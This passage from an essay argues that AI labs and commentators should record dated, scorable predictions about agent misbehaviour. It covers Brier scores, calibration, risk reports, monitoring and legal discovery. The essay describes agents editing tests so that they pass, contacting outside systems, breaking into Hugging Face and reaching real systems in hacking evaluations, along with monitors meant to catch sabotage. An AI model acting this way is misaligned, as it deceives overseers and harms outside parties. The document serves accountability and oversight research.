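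Rubin writes about statistical hypothesis tests, but predictions about agents have a similar weakness. If the judge can change the rule after reading the logs, a forecaster's 5% probability no longer refers to a definite event. The record should therefore list the few reasons for cancelling a prediction, such as the provider withdrawing the model or fewer than 180 of the 200 runs finishing. In all other cases the original rule should stand, even if it now looks badly written. The judge can explain separately what the result would have been under a better rule.

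### Scoring five predictions

In this invented example, an engineer at a laboratory seals five predictions about a coding agent. The laboratory then runs the agent 200 times on tasks in a closed test environment, and a colleague who has not seen the predictions judges the results.

| Event | Probability given | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task in at least half the runs | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
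| It edits the tests to make them pass in at least one run | 70% | Yes | 0.0900 |
| It opens a file of passwords in at least one run | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| The monitor stops at least one harmless run | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| The agent contacts an outside address in at least one run | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, which is 0.257. Saying 50% for everything would have scored 0.250, so the engineer did slightly worse than someone with no opinion. About 70% of the total penalty comes from the prediction about the outside contact. Without that prediction, the score would have been 0.095, which is good.

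The Brier score also discourages hedging with numbers. If the engineer thinks an event has a 5% chance, forecasting 5% gives an expected penalty of 0.0475, while forecasting 50% to be safe guarantees a penalty of 0.25. An honest estimate always has the lowest expected penalty, so a forecaster who cares about the score has no reason to exaggerate or play safe.

Surprisal measures how surprising a single result was, in bits. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that result. Correctly calling one toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit. The engineer gave the outside contact a 5% probability, so its surprisal is 4.3 bits, slightly more than that of correctly calling four tosses in a row.

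A month later, the engineer remembers having given it 40% instead of 5%. That would reduce the surprisal by three bits, to 1.3, because 40% is eight times 5% and each doubling removes one bit. It would also improve the engineer's Brier score from 0.257 to 0.148. A shift of 35 points is much larger than average, but Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted lines imply an equally large shift for an event that someone had given 30%.

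Surprisal is more informative than the Brier score about very unlikely events. If the engineer had given the outside contact 0.1% instead of 5%, the squared difference would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.998, but the surprisal would have risen from 4.3 bits to 10. At a probability of zero, surprisal is infinite, which is a good reason not to give zero to anything that could conceivably happen.

### What a record can correct

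Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, recommend preregistration because hindsight bias and other ordinary biases make it hard to tell predictions from explanations made up afterwards. But van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, write that evidence of preregistration preventing bias "has been lacking", and the conference survey by Blank and colleagues found no sign that it protects against hindsight bias.

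The engineer in the example may likewise go on feeling that the outside contact was fairly likely. But anyone who opens the file will see that the estimate was 5%, which corrects the engineer's claim about the past whether or not the feeling changes.

Rubin (2020) objects more broadly, in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, that a record of old plans doesn't help readers judge a finding if the researchers explain their reasoning, share their data and show that other analyses give the same answer. In *Preregistration criticisms*, Rubin calls the transparency that such records provide relatively narrow because it focuses on what particular researchers predicted at a particular time.

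This argument is reasonable when the question is whether a finding is true. An engineer who wants to know how often an agent contacts outside addresses will learn more from 2,000 new runs than from an old forecast. But a dispute about foreseeability is about what particular people expected at a particular time, and new runs can't show that. Settling such a dispute requires the feature that Rubin considers a limitation.

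### Why one failure says little about calibration

If an AI agent fails in a way that a forecaster gave a 5% chance, that does not prove the forecast was wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Someone who correctly gives a 5% chance to each of 100 independent failures has a 99% chance of seeing at least one happen. Critics who quote only that prediction can make almost any careful forecaster look foolish.

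Testing calibration takes many predictions, especially for rare events. The table gives the approximate number of independent predictions needed for an 80% chance of detecting an error at the usual level of statistical significance.

| Probability stated | How often the events really happen | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 30 |
| 5% | 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10,000 |

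A laboratory that makes ten independent predictions a month, each at 5%, would need about 20 months to find out that such events actually happen 10% of the time. By then it would be testing different models, so the answer might be out of date. A single team could not make enough predictions to run this test for events at 0.1%. Several laboratories could combine their predictions, but that would test them as a group and not any one forecaster.

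Predictions about one evaluation are also rarely independent. If the agent in the example finds a hole in the test environment, it may use it both to contact an outside address and to open the password file. Two hundred predictions about one evaluation therefore provide much less evidence about calibration than one prediction about each of 200 evaluations.

Forecasts of more frequent events give indirect evidence of how well someone estimates rare ones. A forecaster can learn fairly quickly whether the events they give 30% happen about 30% of the time. If the actual rate is far from 30%, readers have reason to distrust the forecaster's 1% estimates too. But a forecaster who is accurate about frequent events may still be wrong about rare ones, which depend on failures they have seldom or never seen.

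### When nobody made a prediction

If nobody listed a failure in advance, the next best method is to ask people who have not heard about it. They read what was available before the evaluation and estimate the chances of several possible results, including some that did not happen. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the average is about 7 points either way with 30 respondents and about 4 with 100.

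The people who organise the poll know the outcome, so they may choose documents that contain the warning signs and leave out hundreds of dull ones. They may also give the answer away by asking about something oddly specific, such as an attack on a company that hosts AI models. They can reduce both problems by asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to select the documents, and by hiding the real failure in a long list of plausible events.

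Finding suitable people who don't know the outcome may be harder. Engineers who have not heard of a famous incident are probably not typical engineers. For a failure that never became public, staff from another department might be suitable. Even then, the poll measures what outsiders would have concluded from a file, which may differ from what the people running the evaluation thought at the time.

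An AI model trained before the failure could also be a respondent. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) give rules for such forecasts in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, though for a different purpose. They ask other models to predict the answers of a model that seems anxious after reading about a trauma, to test whether it is only giving the answers its training text would suggest.

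Under their rules, researchers use at least two forecasting models, none from the developer of the model being studied and, if possible, one trained before the study appeared. They ask each model whether it has information about the study, word the forecasting question in several ways, and report when each model's training data ends. They also decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as a match, and publish every forecast. Human experts could make the forecasts instead, but they would cost more.

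Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of traumatic events and fell after it was given relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. All three responded that they did not know the study, but this is weak evidence that it was absent from their training data, because a model may have learned a result without being able to identify its source. Comparing the date when a model's training data ends with the study's publication date gives better evidence.

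For the Hugging Face break-in, researchers could ask Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a prediction, since AISI had apparently tested it before OpenAI's disclosure. If its training ended before July 2026, it can't have learned the outcome from its training data. The researchers would have to turn off web search and use the original version, since a later update might include news of the incident. They should not ask GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. Schulz and Scheuber exclude copies of the model under study because models are unreliable at predicting themselves, as Blandfort and Pawar also found.

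The forecast would still show what Mythos 5 predicts from the documents, not what people at OpenAI expected. Its value also depends on how well the model predicts this kind of event. The researchers could test this on the files of 50 other evaluations from the same period, some with incidents and most without. If the model gives a 30% chance of a break-in just as often for evaluations without incidents as for those with them, a 30% estimate for the July evaluation would not mean much.

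## Who keeps and publishes predictions, and what discourages it

Dated forecasts of agent misbehaviour are rare, even though recording one takes little effort compared with running an evaluation. AI companies publish a good deal about risk, and some of it amounts to prediction, but seldom in a form that anyone could score.

### What AI companies publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card. The card mostly reports tests the company has already run, so it can't show what the company expected them to find. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model crosses one. A company can write such a framework without estimating how likely a model is to cross a threshold.

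The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, recalls in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the original idea was to agree on the response before the event, and objects that companies loosen the thresholds later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated two of its thresholds in its August 2026 risk report, including the one for automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from such automation was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and seen much other internal data. A threshold would make a poor rule for resolving a prediction if two well-informed parties can disagree about whether it has been crossed.

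Risk reports come closest to predictions, because they rate how likely a company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. One of the risks Anthropic rates is misalignment, where a model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems, for instance by tampering with safety research. The first assessment of this risk is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The next three are in Anthropic's first full *Risk Report* (February 2026), an April update about one model, and the second *Risk Report* (August 2026).

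| Published | Models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

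In February, Anthropic also said that later reports would look back at its key decisions and its progress on safeguards. Reviewing past decisions is a good habit, but it is different from scoring forecasts.

### What would have counted against "low"

The ratings are words, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Using numbers alone would not help much. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next six months at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so a reader who had found them equally credible should now favour the first by only 52% to 48%.

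Smaller events are more informative. Anthropic's rating rests on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight without detection. Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do serious harm inside the company would probably have to try several times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten, but it would catch none if all ten happened somewhere unmonitored.

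Anthropic has since found gaps of this kind. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet.

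Anthropic therefore rated Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about the January case. That case is better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about whether the "very low" rating was wrong, since the harm was far from catastrophic and Claude had reason to think the targets were not real. Mowshowitz cites the first three cases as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company found them only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

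After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which turned up the same four cases and nothing similar or worse. That is fairly reassuring. If staff had recorded beforehand how many more cases they expected, outsiders could now tell whether the company had been too worried or had been lucky.

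In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it moved the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in hacking evaluations had made the company less certain. Outsiders can't judge whether one step was the right amount, because Anthropic had not said in advance how such a discovery would change the rating. The April update has a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment", but it names no particular observation. It says only that the findings might not apply to later models if training changes, so the company would probably redo the analysis.

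The April update contains one conditional prediction. Anthropic expected to give a higher risk rating to a much more capable model with similar tendencies. The next rating was higher, but Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents, so it doesn't clearly confirm the prediction.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

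The doubt about methods is the most serious of these criticisms. If Anthropic's methods would probably produce a "low" rating even when the risk was high, readers learn very little from the rating. The reviewers' reason for agreeing also matters, because it implies a different forecast. A risk kept low by good safeguards could stay low as models improve, but one kept low by weak abilities should rise with each stronger model unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic may have trouble measuring that rise. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer capture gains in capability.

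Anthropic could make a checkable prediction about its monitoring. Before the next report, someone who didn't build the monitor could hide 50 simulated acts of sabotage among ordinary logs, and the monitoring team could give a 95% probability that the monitor will flag at least 40. A monitor that catches 90% of such acts would flag at least 40 about 99% of the time, while one that catches half would almost never do so. Anthropic already evaluates its monitoring, so the extra work would be writing down the expected result first.

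### Commentators who keep score

Ajeya Cotra is one of the few AI commentators who publish dated probabilities and later review them, including a revenue forecast that turned out much too low. Readers can learn more from such a review than from a list of successes.

Expectations about mistakes are usually not recorded before the mistakes are disclosed, as Mowshowitz's article on the August report shows. Of the mistakes that Anthropic disclosed, Mowshowitz writes, "I would have expected some set of mistakes at least as bad". That may be true, but Mowshowitz wrote it after reading the list. Mowshowitz also predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

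This second statement is a real prediction, but it has no probability or deadline, and people could argue about what "seems harmless" means. METR later found that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold. One reader could count this as a success for Mowshowitz, while another could answer that the company never agreed that it had crossed the threshold. A scorable version might give a 40% chance that, by 30 June 2027, an outside evaluator will publish a finding that an Anthropic model crossed a threshold, and that Anthropic will not have taken the steps its framework prescribes within 60 days.

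Commentators risk less than companies by publishing predictions, since nobody is likely to sue a blogger for having put the chance of a break-in at 5%. They mainly risk their reputation, because critics can quote their misses, and they can avoid that by not publishing probabilities.

### How an estimate can be used in court

A company's written estimate of harm can become evidence against it. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and divided the total by 41 million cars. Lawyers used the memo against General Motors in a 1999 trial in Los Angeles over a fire that had burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later reduced to about $1.2 billion.

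Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, such a record can also help a defendant. Suppose a company writes that an agent has a 5% chance of destroying $1 million worth of a customer's data, an expected loss of $50,000. If a safeguard that would prevent the loss costs $100,000, the record supports the company's decision not to buy it. If the safeguard costs $10,000 and the company declines to buy it, the record proves that the company knew the risk and that the safeguard was worth the money. Without a record, jurors have to estimate the probability after learning that the harm occurred, and Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment suggests that they will tend to overestimate it.

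Companies may still prefer not to write down their risk estimates. Jurors may be appalled that a company put a price on an injury, even if the arithmetic is sound, and a plaintiff's lawyer can pick the one alarming estimate out of hundreds. A company with no written estimates can still be negligent if it should have known about a risk, but that is harder to prove than producing a memo that shows it knew.

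One legal proposal would make it less useful for a company to claim ignorance. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) addresses the problem that nobody can sue an AI system, while the people behind it can say they did not foresee what it chose to do. Courts would examine how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They would use this evidence to divide fault among the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed the system, and its users. A developer might then have to answer for a harm that its agent had predicted in its logs, even if no employee had read them.

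Relying on recorded predictions to judge foreseeability can reward developers for not making them. A company that keeps few logs, or never has its models list what could go wrong, leaves a court less evidence to find. Under Mukherjee and Chang's framework, a court could partly address this by treating missing logs as a flaw in the safety design. Ordinary people might agree, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed a developer that had skipped its tests about as much as one that had ignored a warning.

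A harder problem is that an agent asked what could go wrong can produce hundreds of answers, and after a failure one of them will probably match. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at predicting their own misbehaviour, so a matching prediction may have been useless as a warning. To judge this fairly, a court would need to know how many similar predictions the logs contained and how often they had come true.

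### Subpoenas and candour

OpenAI faces several official demands for information. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general began investigating whether the company's practices had violated state consumer protection law (Gold 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. California opened an investigation in September and later issued its own subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By late November, AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

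These demands could help establish what OpenAI's staff expected. If anyone wrote in June that a break-in was likely, or almost impossible, the message may now survive long enough for an investigator to read it. But employees also learn from the demands that an attorney general may one day read their estimates. An engineer who would have written "10%" may write "some risk" instead, or raise the matter by phone. No study appears to have measured how often this happens at AI companies.

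Publicity can have a similar effect. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said its incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the statement back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this could have been handled better. The same incidents had contributed to Anthropic's less favourable risk rating, so its risk report was more candid than the letter.

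Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their expectations private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A detailed forecast of the next model's capabilities would presumably be confidential for the same reason.

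### Ways to make recording safer

A company could deposit its predictions with an outside evaluator before each test. The evaluator could confirm the date and see both failed and successful predictions, while competitors would see none of them. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Preparing to hand over documents can also be useful, since Anthropic's staff found the missed transcripts while doing so.

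Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate, which weakens this arrangement. As Singh notes, METR admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced its judgements while it drafted and redacted its report on the Hugging Face incident, although it stands by its main conclusions. A deposit also doesn't remove the legal risk, because lawyers can subpoena the evaluator. The company should at least publish a hash of the file when it makes the deposit, so that outsiders know the file exists and can ask for it.

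If a company committed to publishing its predictions 12 months after a test, this would ease some of the commercial worries, because competitors would learn little of current value. But a year is a long time in a dispute about an AI failure. Mowshowitz thought even the one-month gap between the August report's cut-off date and its publication was quite long. Delayed release would be more useful for studying calibration than for settling an argument about a recent incident, unless the company also promised to release the predictions early after a serious failure. The predictions could also still be subpoenaed before their release.

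Legislators could restrict the use of forecasts in court, as they have done for some safety records in other fields. In the United States, plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A 2005 law similarly protects analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but not patients' original medical records. A law for AI could protect forecasts that a company deposits with an approved evaluator, while leaving logs, alerts and messages open to the courts.

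Protecting forecasts from use in lawsuits would remove the strongest reason for not writing an estimate down. But an injured person might lose the best proof that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, and companies would be tempted to label embarrassing documents as safety forecasts. Legislators could limit both problems by protecting only forecasts deposited before a test, and by letting a judge read them when other evidence indicates that the company ignored a known risk.

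Independent investigators could also read earlier records after an incident. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst failures. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. This access would help explain why an agent misbehaved. To judge whether anyone should have expected it, investigators would also need earlier risk estimates, meeting minutes and the reasons for decisions.

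The Hugging Face investigation shows why scope matters. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They received about 1,300 transcripts, but the warnings in May and June fell outside that period. Singh argues that investigators should be able to examine a company's decisions, and that companies should record their evidence and reasons for restarting an evaluation after a problem. Such a record from 7 July would show how far the repairs had reassured OpenAI's staff.

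If investigations were compulsory, evaluators would have less reason to worry about not being invited back. But the investigators would still know the outcome, so colleagues who don't should review the earlier files. Compulsory access might also make staff more guarded in what they write, so it may be better to combine it with some legal protection.

### What the rules require now

Current rules mostly require companies to assess risks, report incidents or accept outside checks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers could include probabilities in these summaries, but the law doesn't require them to predict the results of their evaluations.

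Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This is a forecast of when new capabilities will arrive, not of how an agent will behave in a particular test.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would make independent verification mandatory. OpenAI supports that provision, according to Singh. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the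 act that was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and that would have overridden much state law.

Auditors can ask for any document a company has, but they can only see forecasts that someone wrote down. The standards due in January could require companies to record, before each evaluation of dangerous behaviour, what their staff expect to happen and how likely they think it is.
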